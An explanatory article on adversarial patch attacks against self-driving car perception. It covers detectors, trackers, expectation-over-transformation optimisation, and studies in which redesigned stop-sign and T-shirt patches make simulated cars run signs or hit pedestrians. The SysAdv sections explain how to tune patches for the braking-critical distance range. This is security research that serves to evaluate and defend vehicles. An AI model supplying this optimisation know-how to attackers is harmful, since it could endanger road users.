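# Whether attacks on perception change how a self-driving car drives

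## How does a self-driving car turn camera images into driving decisions?

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle, is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over. A Level 4 system, used in self-driving taxis, needs no driver within a limited operating area. In both, neural networks turn camera images, often together with lidar and radar readings, into a description of the surroundings. A well-documented weakness of neural networks is that someone can make their output wrong by changing their input in the right way.

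A perception attack exploits this weakness by deliberately altering the scene or the sensor data. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of work up to 2021, collected 53 papers on attacks on self-driving cars and defences against them, the earliest from 2017. More than 86% dealt with perception, and none with the forecasting and planning software that comes after it. But a wrong box around an object in one image does harm only if the error gets through the remaining software and changes what the brakes, throttle or steering do.

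### A stopped car ahead, stage by stage

The traditional design is a modular stack, in which separate programs handle detection, tracking, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its output to the next. Suppose the self-driving car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and another car is stopped in its lane 45 m ahead.

The detector is a neural network that receives one camera image. For each object it returns a box, a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes with low scores. An ordinary detector keeps no information from one image to the next. Further processing estimates the box's distance and position on the road, and the rest of the driving software then receives a stopped car as a labelled box. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists this compression of moving objects into three-dimensional boxes among the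 drawbacks of modular systems. For instance, the later software receives no information about the car's hazard lights unless engineers have built a separate detector for them.

The tracker receives the boxes from each image and links them into one track per object, a task called multi-object tracking. Each track stores a position, a size, an estimated velocity and a count of recent detections and misses. A common method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the object's position at the time of the new image and takes a weighted average of that prediction and the detector's new box. Trackers typically confirm a track only after several detections and delete it only after several misses. The tracker then outputs an object with an identity and a velocity, which is close to zero in this example.

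Trajectory prediction uses the recent history of each tracked object, usually with a map, to forecast its position over the next few seconds. If the object is a car that has not moved, the forecast is that it will stay in the same spot. The planner combines the forecasts with the self-driving car's position, the route and the traffic rules to compute a path and a speed for each point along it. Here, the speeds fall to zero a few metres behind the stopped car. The controller compares the planned speed with the measured speed many times a second, cuts the throttle and applies the brake.

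Researchers can assemble such a stack from public parts. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) joined a Kalman-filter tracker to a lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The standard autopilot in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator, uses a much cruder version. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes how this autopilot follows its route at a target speed of 6 metres per second, but sets the throttle to 0 and the brake to 1 when another vehicle is inside a trigger area ahead. It reads the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so it has no detector to attack.

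An error can shrink or grow each time one module passes its output to the next. If the detector misses the stopped car in a single image, the tracker estimates the car's position from earlier images, and the planner's input hardly changes. But if the detected box drifts sideways over several images, the tracker can estimate a sideways velocity, and the predictor can then forecast that the car will leave the lane, which would be a reason not to brake.

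### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model replaces the modular chain with a learned system that maps sensor data to control commands or a planned path. ALVINN, an early neural network, already mapped road images to steering commands. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that the term "end-to-end" has since broadened. Many current models still contain recognisable stages. UniAD, from 2023, has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised all of them around the quality of the final plan. In a modular stack, by contrast, engineers tune the detector for detection accuracy, and improving that may do little to improve the plan.

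In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry-grade systems were predominantly modular and that end-to-end designs served only for demonstration. By 2026, however, *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues) described driving systems as having moved from the modular approach towards the end-to-end one. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists fewer components as an advantage of end-to-end systems and a lack of interpretability as a drawback. That drawback makes attacks harder to study. In a modular system, an investigator can check whether the stopped car's box, track or forecast went wrong, but the parts of many end-to-end models exchange only internal numerical features, so there may be no track to check.

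These models have two main forms of output. Some return steering, throttle and brake commands directly, and others return waypoints, a short list of future positions for the vehicle to pass through. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists nine open-source models from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition in the simulator. Six of them output waypoints, and one of those, TCP, also outputs commands. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes TCP's final action as a weighted mix of the two. Neither form is clearly safer. The original TCP paper, *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2022), reports that models that output commands directly often hit other vehicles more, while the fixed controllers that turn waypoints into commands can do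 worse in complicated situations.

### From waypoints to pedals

That fixed controller is usually a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It works on an error e, the difference between a target and a measured value, and computes

output = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constant gains K by trial.

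*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in enough detail to work through by hand. One controller handles speed, and its target is the average distance between successive waypoints divided by the time between them. Waypoints 3 m and half a second apart therefore give a target of 6 m/s. When a stopped car blocks the lane, a well-trained model places the waypoints closer together and the target falls. The controller ignores negative throttle values and brakes only when the target drops below 2 km/h, which at half-second intervals means waypoints less than about 28 cm apart. An attack that only halved the spacing would make this vehicle coast rather than brake.

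A second controller handles steering. It fits a circular arc to all the waypoints and aims at a point on the arc. Chen and colleagues chose this method because it averages out errors in single waypoints, so an attacker who displaces only one waypoint has little effect on the steering. Some models also apply hand-written rules. In TCP and NEAT, another Leaderboard model, if the direction of the waypoints differs too much from the direction of the next GPS target on the route, the software steers towards the GPS target instead.

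### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a neural network gives a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the classic form, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but only by up to a small amount ε, so that people don't notice. The simplest method computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel, then changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. An attack is called targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

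An attacker needs the model's parameters to compute that gradient, and having them is called white-box access. A black-box attacker, who lacks the parameters, can query the model and use its confidence scores, query it and use only its final answers, or build the example on a different model and hope that it transfers. Access can also be partial. Wong and colleagues gave their attacker the parameters of the image-processing model but not the PID controller or the GPS rules.

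An adversarial patch is less subtle than a change to the whole image, but more practical. The attacker changes only a limited area, such as a printed sheet on a sign or on the road, and may use any colours within it. As the vehicle moves, the sheet's image in the camera grows, tilts, blurs and changes colour with the light. A pattern optimised for a single picture usually stops working under these changes.

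Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, distances, lighting and camera noise, and then looks for the altered input x′ that maximises

E[log P(target class | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T, d measures the visible difference from the original x, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. In practice the computer draws a fresh batch of simulated views at every step, averages the gradient over them and adjusts the pattern. Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. It did so in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints and gave the right answer in 2. A baseball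 that they had coloured to pass for an espresso was less convincing, at 59 of 100. Robustness has a price, since a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change.

For driving, the simulated views have to resemble what a car's camera sees as it approaches along a road. Wong and colleagues drove each model through the chosen location several times and recorded its camera images. They projected the candidate patch into each image at the correct size and angle, varied its colours and blurred it, then searched for the single pattern that worked best across all the images. To make a waypoint model stop, they searched for a pattern that brought the waypoints as close to the vehicle as possible, because the speed controller brakes when those distances are short.

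### What counts as success

The turtle's 82% is a component-level success rate, the share of frames or cases in which the attacked model alone gives the wrong output. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole vehicle does, such as a false stop, a rule violation or a collision. Shen and colleagues give two reasons why component-level success may not lead to a system-level effect. The model may err while the object is still too far away for braking to matter, or the tracker may keep following the object through the frames the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues found that stop-sign attacks with component-level success rates of up to 71% caused no violations. In principle, an attack with a low average success rate could still change how the vehicle drives if the model repeatedly misses the object in the few metres where braking has to begin.

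The type of test matters as much as the measure used. An open-loop test runs the driving software on recorded data, so its decisions don't affect what it receives next. The usual score is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but Guan and colleagues object that they cannot measure recovery from the software's own mistakes. In a closed-loop test, each decision moves the vehicle and so changes the next sensor input. This feedback can strengthen or weaken an attack. A patch that slows the vehicle stays in view for longer, whereas one that nudges it sideways may move out of the camera's best viewing angle and give the software a chance to correct. Closed-loop tests nearly always take place in a simulator, whose images and physics differ from those of real driving.

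Many closed-loop attack studies report CARLA's driving score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines it as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A vehicle that completes 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. If it finishes the route but hits a second vehicle, it scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. Competitors noticed that stopping early could earn a higher score, and CARLA's maintainers changed the formula in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients). The coefficient for a vehicle collision is 0.7, so the same two drives score about 47.1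 and 41.7. Stopping early still earns the higher score in this example, but by a smaller margin. Because the formulas differ, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

A single score also combines different kinds of failure. Under version 1.0, a car scores 30 if a patch stops it permanently after it has driven 30% of the route without an infraction, and 25 if it finishes the route but hits two pedestrians. Studies are more informative when they report route completion and infractions separately.

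### What a system-level test has to model

Wang and colleagues list three things a test must include to show a system-level effect. The first is the rest of the driving software, which for an attack on a detector means tracking, planning and control, running in closed loop.

The effect of an attack also depends on the vehicle's physics, including its braking and steering limits and the position of its cameras. Wang and colleagues give a braking distance of about 15 m from 30 mph, which implies a deceleration of roughly 6 m/s². Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same brakes need about 10 m from 25 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. If an attack hides a stopped car until it is 15 m away, the approaching vehicle has room to stop at 25 mph but crashes at 35 mph, even without counting the time the tracker needs to create a track.

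The last part is the driving scenario and the attacker's goal. The scenario fixes the speed limit, the lane width and the object's position relative to the lane. Earlier experimenters often filmed a stop sign while moving straight towards it, although real signs stand at the roadside and a passing camera records them from a changing angle. The goal determines what to measure. For an attack that hides a stop sign, the measure is the share of runs in which the vehicle crosses the stop line. For a patch meant to block traffic, it is whether the vehicle stops on an empty road, which a count of collisions would miss.

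## Why can a car keep braking for an object its detector has missed?

The planner in a modular stack uses the tracker's list of objects, and an object can stay on that list after the detector stops finding it. How long it stays depends mainly on one setting, and the values published for driving software range from 5 to 60 frames.

### Predict, match, correct

Many trackers follow the design of SORT, a deliberately simple tracker introduced in Bewley, Ge and colleagues' *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). More advanced trackers such as DeepSORT, BoT-SORT and ByteTrack still build on it, according to *Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking using YOLOv8 and SORT on a SoC FPGA* (2025).

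For each object, SORT's Kalman filter stores the centre, area and aspect ratio of the box, and how fast the centre and area are changing. To predict the next box, the filter assumes that the object has kept its velocity. For a single quantity, such as distance, the correction by the detector's measurement is

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + N)

where P is the variance of the prediction and N is the variance of the detector's errors. Suppose the filter predicts that a stopped car is 30 m ahead, the detector's box puts it at 31 m, and N is three times P. Then K is 1/4 and the new estimate is 30.25 m. If the detector returns no box for the car, there is nothing to correct, so the prediction becomes the estimate and P grows. When a box does return, the larger P gives it more weight.

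Before it corrects any track, the tracker has to pair the new boxes with the existing tracks. SORT measures how well a box fits a track by intersection over union (IoU), the area the detected and predicted boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, have an IoU of 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total IoU, and the tracker rejects any pair below a minimum IoU. The tracker starts a candidate track for each unmatched box. If an existing track has no match, the tracker continues it from its prediction alone and adds one to its count of misses. In the SORT pseudocode in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), every match resets this count to zero, so one correct detection restarts the count even after a long series of misses.

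The tracker creates a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls H the hit count and R the reserved age. The table converts some published settings into time and into distance travelled at 30 mph. The figures for Apollo and for Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system, are based on an assumed 20 frames a second, which is common for vehicle cameras.

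| Setting | H | R | Frames per second | Time until deletion | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended at 30 frames a second | 6 | 60 | 30 | 2 s | 27 m |
| Research paper | 4 | 40 | 20 | 2 s | 27 m |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 20 (assumed) | 0.3 s | 4 m |
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 20 (assumed) | 0.25 s | 3.4 m |

The first two rows are the same setting. *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019) sets H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. It uses those values because they gave the best tracking accuracy on the training videos of MOT16, a general tracking benchmark, so they are not evidence about what is safe in a car. Wang and colleagues report much shorter settings for Apollo and Autoware.AI. SORT is stricter still and deletes a track after a single missed frame, because Bewley and colleagues considered constant velocity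 a poor predictor of real motion and weren't trying to recover lost objects.

### Where the 98% figure comes from

Suppose the detector misses an object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The chance that it misses the object in R consecutive frames is then p^R. For R = 60, this is 0.98^60, or about 0.30, at a miss rate of 98%, but only about 0.002 at a miss rate of 90%. For R = 6, a 90% miss rate gives 0.9^6, or about 0.53. On a single run of R frames, an attack that causes a 90% miss rate would therefore succeed about half the time against Apollo's setting (R = 6) and almost never against the recommended setting (R = 60).

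In the best-known claim of this kind, Jia and colleagues said that an attack that only hides an object from the detector needs a success rate above 98% to affect tracking. The figure comes from 59/60, since an attack that fools the detector in 59 of 60 frames still leaves one detection, which resets the count of missed frames and preserves the track. They also said that no published attack came close to that rate at the time.

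The claim correctly states what guarantees a deletion at R = 60, but it does not set a threshold for the average success rate, because deletion depends on whether the misses are consecutive. If frames are independent, an attack that succeeds on each frame with probability 59/60 would still fail to cause 60 misses in a row in about 64% of 60-frame runs. An attack that does fool the detector for 60 frames in a row will delete the track, even if its average success rate over the whole approach is low.

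Misses are likely to come in clusters. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves only 67 cm between images, so the object's size, angle and lighting hardly change, and whatever caused one miss is probably still present in the next frame. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, observed that ordinary detectors misclassify or lose objects for several time-steps in a row even without an attack. If the overall miss rate stays at 90% but each miss has a 0.99 probability of being followed by another, the chance of missing the object in all 60 frames of a given run is 0.9 × 0.99^59, or about 0.50, compared with 0.002 if misses were independent.

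Misses also cluster by distance. Wang and colleagues tested one printed stop-sign attack on the YOLOv5 detector, and its success rate averaged 41% between 4 and 45 m. It succeeded in every frame beyond 35 m, where the detector seldom found even an unaltered sign, but almost never succeeded between 5 and 20 m. Their simulation reproduced these differences, but within each 5 m band it dropped detections independently at random, which probably understates how often long runs of misses occur.

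The formula p^R also covers only one run, but the attacker gets many overlapping chances as the car approaches. Over 45 frames, which is about 30 m of road at 30 mph and 20 frames a second, a detector that independently misses half the frames has a 29% chance of producing at least one run of six misses, compared with 1.6% for a single run. With R = 40, the extra chances hardly help the attacker because few runs of that length fit into 45 frames. Even at a 90% miss rate, the chance is about 2%. A short R therefore weakens the protection both by making each run easier to complete and by allowing more attempts.

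A track can also fail before R frames have passed. Jia and colleagues tried a plain hiding attack on 20 driving clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the object's box no longer matched any existing track once the attack had stopped. Even attacks lasting fewer than R frames succeeded in up to about 25% of cases. They attributed this to the camera car sometimes changing heading while the object was missing, which made the predicted box drift away from the real one. When the detector found the object again, the tracker treated it as new and waited for H detections before reporting it.

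### Which stretch of road decides the outcome

A missing track changes the outcome only if it is missing when the car needs to brake. From 30 mph, a car needs about 15 m to stop at 6 m/s², the hardest braking that Wang and colleagues modelled, and about 26 m at 3.4 m/s², which they use as a safe deceleration. These distances follow from the formula v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration.

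To make a car run a stop sign that its tracker has already confirmed, an attacker must get the track deleted by the time the car reaches its braking distance. The detector must therefore start missing the sign at least R frames earlier. With maximum braking, the braking distance is 15 m. With Apollo's R of 6, the car travels another 4 m during the misses, so they can start as late as 19 m from the line. With R = 60 at 30 frames a second, it travels another 27 m, so they must start by 42 m. But YOLOv5 detected an unaltered sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, and in none beyond 40 m. With R = 60, the attacker therefore has no time to get a confirmed track deleted and must stop the tracker from creating one.

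Hiding a roadside sign may be easier than the 98% figure suggests, because R protects only objects that already have a track. The patch is on the sign before the car comes into range, so the attacker only needs to prevent H detections in a row. If the detector independently finds the sign in half the frames and H = 6, the chance of six consecutive detections within 45 frames is again 29%, so the tracker would usually fail to confirm the sign. With H = 4, it would confirm the sign about 79% of the time. Jia and colleagues' threshold applies much better to a car that the vehicle has been following for a while than to a roadside sign.

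If the detector misses a sign until the car is closer than its braking distance, the car cannot stop in time even if the detector then finds the sign. Hiding the sign any longer does not help the attacker. Wang and colleagues therefore concentrate their attack on what they call the system-critical range, which runs from the minimum braking distance to the farthest distance at which the detector normally finds the object.

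This argument covers only whether the car crosses the line, and braking too late to stop can still reduce the speed of a collision. A car doing 30 mph that starts braking at 6 m/s² only 10 m before a stopped vehicle hits it at about 17 mph. The argument also applies only if the car hasn't already begun to brake. A car that began braking for the sign at 3.4 m/s² from 26 m is still doing about 18 mph when it is 10 m from the line. With R = 6, a third of a second of misses at that point would delete the track, and a planner that relied on the track alone would have no reason to keep braking. In practice, attacks are hard to carry out at this distance. Wang and colleagues found generally lower success rates at close range, and the YOLOv5 attack described above failed in every measured frame between 5 and 15 m.

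### The price of keeping tracks longer

A large R also keeps objects that don't exist on the tracker's list for longer. At R = 60 and 30 frames a second, a false vehicle that has gained a track stays on the list for two seconds after its last false box. Jia and colleagues point out that a false vehicle in the lane could cause an emergency stop. At R = 6 and the same frame rate, the false vehicle stays for a fifth of a second, which may be too short for the car to do more than brake briefly.

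A long R also gives errors in the predicted position more time to grow. If the filter has the sideways velocity wrong by 0.5 m/s, the predicted position is off by 1 m after two seconds, which can put the tracked car on the wrong side of a lane marking. Bewley and colleagues gave this drift as one reason for deleting unmatched tracks. An attacker can also cause it with a few false boxes that pull the track off its object.

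H has the opposite trade-off. With a low value, the car confirms real pedestrians quickly, but also false objects. If a detector produces a false box by accident in 10% of frames, independently, the probability of three in a row is one in a thousand, and of six in a row, one in a million. If a deliberate attack produces the box in 90% of frames, those probabilities are 0.73 and 0.53. Raising H therefore filters out accidental boxes very well but attacks rather poorly, and it delays the confirmation of all real objects.

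Sensor fusion, which combines the camera with lidar or radar, is another backup besides tracking. Jha and colleagues describe tracking as redundancy in time and fusion as redundancy in space. A car that has lost its camera track of an object may still brake because its lidar detects the same object. Fusion helps less with a stop sign, because the car has to read what is painted on a flat surface, and only the camera is likely to be able to do that.

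### Cars that store a sign until they pass it

Some production cars keep signs for far longer than any of these trackers would. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four unnamed 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. These cars read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the cars still had the sign stored after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed that spot. The fourth lost its stop sign within 20 seconds. By comparison, object tracking typically holds a detection for less than 3 seconds.

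Storing signs by location makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to create. Divide the approach into m periods, each just long enough for the system to store a sign, and suppose that the attack succeeds in each period with probability x, independently of the others. Hiding a sign requires success in every period, which has probability x^m, while making a false sign appear requires success in at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula to three published hiding attacks, using the success rates they had measured at each distance. The average success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. Because the formula assumes that the periods are independent, the drop would be smaller if misses were clustered.

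The researchers also tested attacks meant to hide signs from the cars, using patterns optimised on other models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other models. The researchers suggest that sign storage may be a major reason for the gap.

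Their results give only weak support for this. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, which was one of the three that stored signs. The car that did not store them resisted all six stop-sign attacks. The patterns may have failed to fool most of the cars' detectors, which would produce the same result with or without storage. The low test speed also made the attacks harder. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 m from the sign. That approach takes 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than 4 at 30 mph, so each car had several times as many chances to detect and store the sign as it would have on a road.

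## Do attacks that hide stop signs and pedestrians cause violations and crashes?

In simulation, the stop-sign attacks published by 2022 almost never made a car run the sign, although they hid it from the detector in many frames. Attacks redesigned to account for the car's braking distance made cars run the sign in most tests. An attack that hides pedestrians caused collisions in nearly half the runs, even without the redesign.

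Shen and colleagues write in their survey that a 2017 paper claimed there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in the detectors of self-driving cars, and that two papers in 2018 then demonstrated physical attacks that worked. But none of the stop-sign papers in the survey tested what the car did next. Of all the papers on camera-based object detection, only 7.4% included such a test.

### The first tests with a complete driving stack

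To fill this gap, Shen and colleagues built PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security), which connects a modular stack to a driving simulator called SVL. They tested three attacks that put an optimised pattern on a stop sign so that a detector misses it: ShapeShifter against the detector Faster R-CNN, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) against YOLOv2, and SIB, named after the paper *Seeing Isn't Believing*, against YOLOv3. They could not reproduce SIB's published strength, so they made the simulator drop detections at the published rates, which ranged from 32% to 94% depending on distance and angle.

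The tests covered 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 mph), weather and light, although the results table varies weather and light only at 25 mph. RP2 and SIB caused no violations at any speed, and ShapeShifter caused them only at 10 mph, although all three attacks looked strong on the detector alone. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. At 10 mph, RP2 and SIB each hid it from the detector for 50 consecutive frames.

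The tracker's settings explain why speed mattered. Shen and colleagues used R = 40 at 20 frames a second, so the tracker deleted the sign only after the detector had missed it for two seconds. Their planner braked at 3.4 m/s². At 10 mph, a car travels 9 m in two seconds and needs another 3 m to stop, so the misses must begin at least 12 m from the line. That distance rises to 20 m at 15 mph and 41 m at 25 mph. ShapeShifter worked best at close range, so it could only succeed against a slow car.

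ShapeShifter also scored close to 100% on the 50-frame measure at speeds where the car always stopped. This is probably because the camera keeps recording while the car brakes and waits at the line, when missing the sign no longer matters.

One version of the stack could also look up the sign in a detailed map, and the car running it stopped at every speed, including 10 mph. Hiding a sign from the camera therefore works only if the car has no other record of the sign.

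### From filmed signs to simulated drives

Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PASS, replaced simulated images with measurements from real signs. They chose the most effective published attack for each of four detectors: RP2 for YOLOv2, SIB for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and FTE (named after the 2022 paper *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*) for YOLOv5. They also tried FTE on YOLOv3.

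None of the original researchers supplied source code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE. For SIB, they printed sign images that its inventors had shared. Their version of RP2 hid the sign in 61% of frames within 30 feet, close to the original 63.5%. SIB hardly worked against Faster R-CNN, perhaps because Wang and colleagues used a differently trained copy of the detector.

The researchers printed the signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided this stretch into nine distance bands and measured each detector's miss rate in each band, using at least 400 frames for each rate. In the simulator, they gave the software the sign's true position but randomly withheld it at the miss rate for the current distance. The tracker, planner and controller then worked as usual.

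The simulated car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, with ten runs for each combination of attack, detector and speed. No run ended in a violation. Ten runs are too few to rule out a modest violation rate, but an attack that caused violations most of the time would almost certainly have caused at least one.

### How much did the patches add?

RP2's component-level success rate of 71.2% is compatible with zero violations because the rate overstates the patch's effect. It is a plain average over the nine distance bands, and it counts every frame in which the sign goes undetected as a success for the attack. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m, so five of the nine bands would count as complete successes without a patch.

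The table applies the same average to the unaltered signs, using the detection rates that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Detector | Attack | Misses, unaltered sign | Misses, attacked sign | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | RP2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | SIB | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | FTE | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv5 | FTE | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5% | 0% |

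RP2 raised the miss rate by only about 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Much of the difference between 71% and zero therefore comes from how researchers counted success.

The short range of the older detectors also makes the zeros harder to interpret. In their later comparison, Wang and colleagues include only the speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, which excludes YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. Those exclusions suggest that the car sometimes failed to stop for unaltered signs, yet their first results table lists zero violations for unaltered signs at all three speeds.

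When the detector could see the sign well, the patches failed to hide it just before the car had to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker confirmed the sign while the car could still stop in time.

### Why the patches failed at the braking distance

Wang and colleagues found two faults in how earlier researchers had used expectation over transformation, the method of optimising a patch's pattern over many simulated views.

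One fault was the choice of sign sizes. Earlier attackers drew the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range, so that a sign 40 pixels wide appeared in the optimisation as often as one 400 pixels wide. A real approach looks different. For a simple camera, the size of the sign in pixels is

s = f · L / D

where L is the sign's real size, D is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the sign is 30 pixels wide at 40 m. It reaches 60 pixels at 20 m, 120 pixels at 10 m and 240 pixels at 5 m. The first doubling takes 20 m of driving and the last takes 5 m, so at constant speed the camera records four times as many frames during the first.

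If the car starts at distance D₀ and drives at speed v while the camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s is

F(s) = (D₀ − f · L / s) · η / v

The derivative gives the number of frames per pixel of size:

dF/ds = η · f · L / (v · s²)

The frequency of a size s therefore falls as 1/s². In one test, Wang and colleagues used sizes from 30 to 416 pixels. With uniform sampling, 82% of the optimisation goes to signs larger than 100 pixels, but those sizes make up only about 25% of the frames in a real approach. Weighting the sizes by 1/s² instead gives every metre of road the same influence on the pattern.

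Earlier researchers also erred by choosing the range of sizes without considering where the car has to brake. The large sizes in the optimisation came from the last few metres, where the car can no longer stop.

This wasted effort matters because a pattern that has to work at every size works less well at some of them. Wang and colleagues showed this in a purely simulated test of RP2 on YOLOv2. When they optimised the patch for sizes of 30 to 416 pixels, it hid the sign in 99% of frames at 4 to 5 m, but in at most 1% between 10 and 20 m. When they optimised it for 30 to 100 pixels, it hid the sign in only 7% of frames at 4 to 5 m, but in 68% between 10 and 15 m and 81% between 15 and 20 m.

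### What the redesigned patches did

The redesign, SysAdv, corrects both faults by limiting the optimisation to the system-critical range and weighting each size s in that range by 1/s². Wang and colleagues applied it to RP2 and FTE, printed the new signs, and repeated the filming and the simulated drives.

The average success rate within the critical range rose from 31% to 69% across the three pairings of attack and detector. The table gives the resulting violation rates, including those for each correction alone.

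| Detector and attack | Speed | Original | 1/s² weighting only | Critical range only | Both (SysAdv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

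SysAdv averages about 70%, compared with 20% for the weighting alone and 28% for the range alone. Neither correction did much by itself against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, the two newer detectors in the table.

Unlike ShapeShifter in the PASS tests, the SysAdv patches worked better on faster cars. A car going 35 mph needs about 20 m to brake, and the patch for YOLOv5 hid the stop sign in 93% to nearly 100% of frames between 20 and 35 m. A car going 25 mph needs only 10 m, and the same patch hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m, so the slower car can detect the sign while it still has room to stop.

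The standard SysAdv patch caused no violations at 25 mph, and reaching even 10% required a special version. For that version, Wang and colleagues added a term to the optimisation that favours smooth patterns. This raised the success rate between 10 and 15 m from 4% to 42%, but lowered it between 20 and 25 m from 93% to 24%. An attacker who doesn't know how fast the car will approach would have to choose at which distances to accept a lower success rate.

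### Hidden pedestrians

Unlike the stop-sign result, the result for pedestrians was not zero. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversarial T-shirt, a 2020 attack in which a pattern on a pedestrian's shirt makes the detector miss the person. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the simulated car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with the SysAdv version.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
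|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

On average, the original shirt caused a collision in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. So at least some component-level attacks from before SysAdv did affect driving. At 35 mph, the original shirt pattern worked better than the original stop-sign patch because YOLOv5 missed the pedestrian in 37% of frames between 20 and 25 m, just before the braking distance, and missed the FTE sign in only 12%.

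A miss rate of 37% could cause crashes in 60% of runs because a tracker that needs four detections in a row (H = 4) would often fail to confirm the pedestrian in time. A car at 35 mph covers those 5 m in about six frames, assuming 20 frames a second. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each frame with probability 0.63, independently of the other frames, the chance of four detections in a row within six frames is about 27%.

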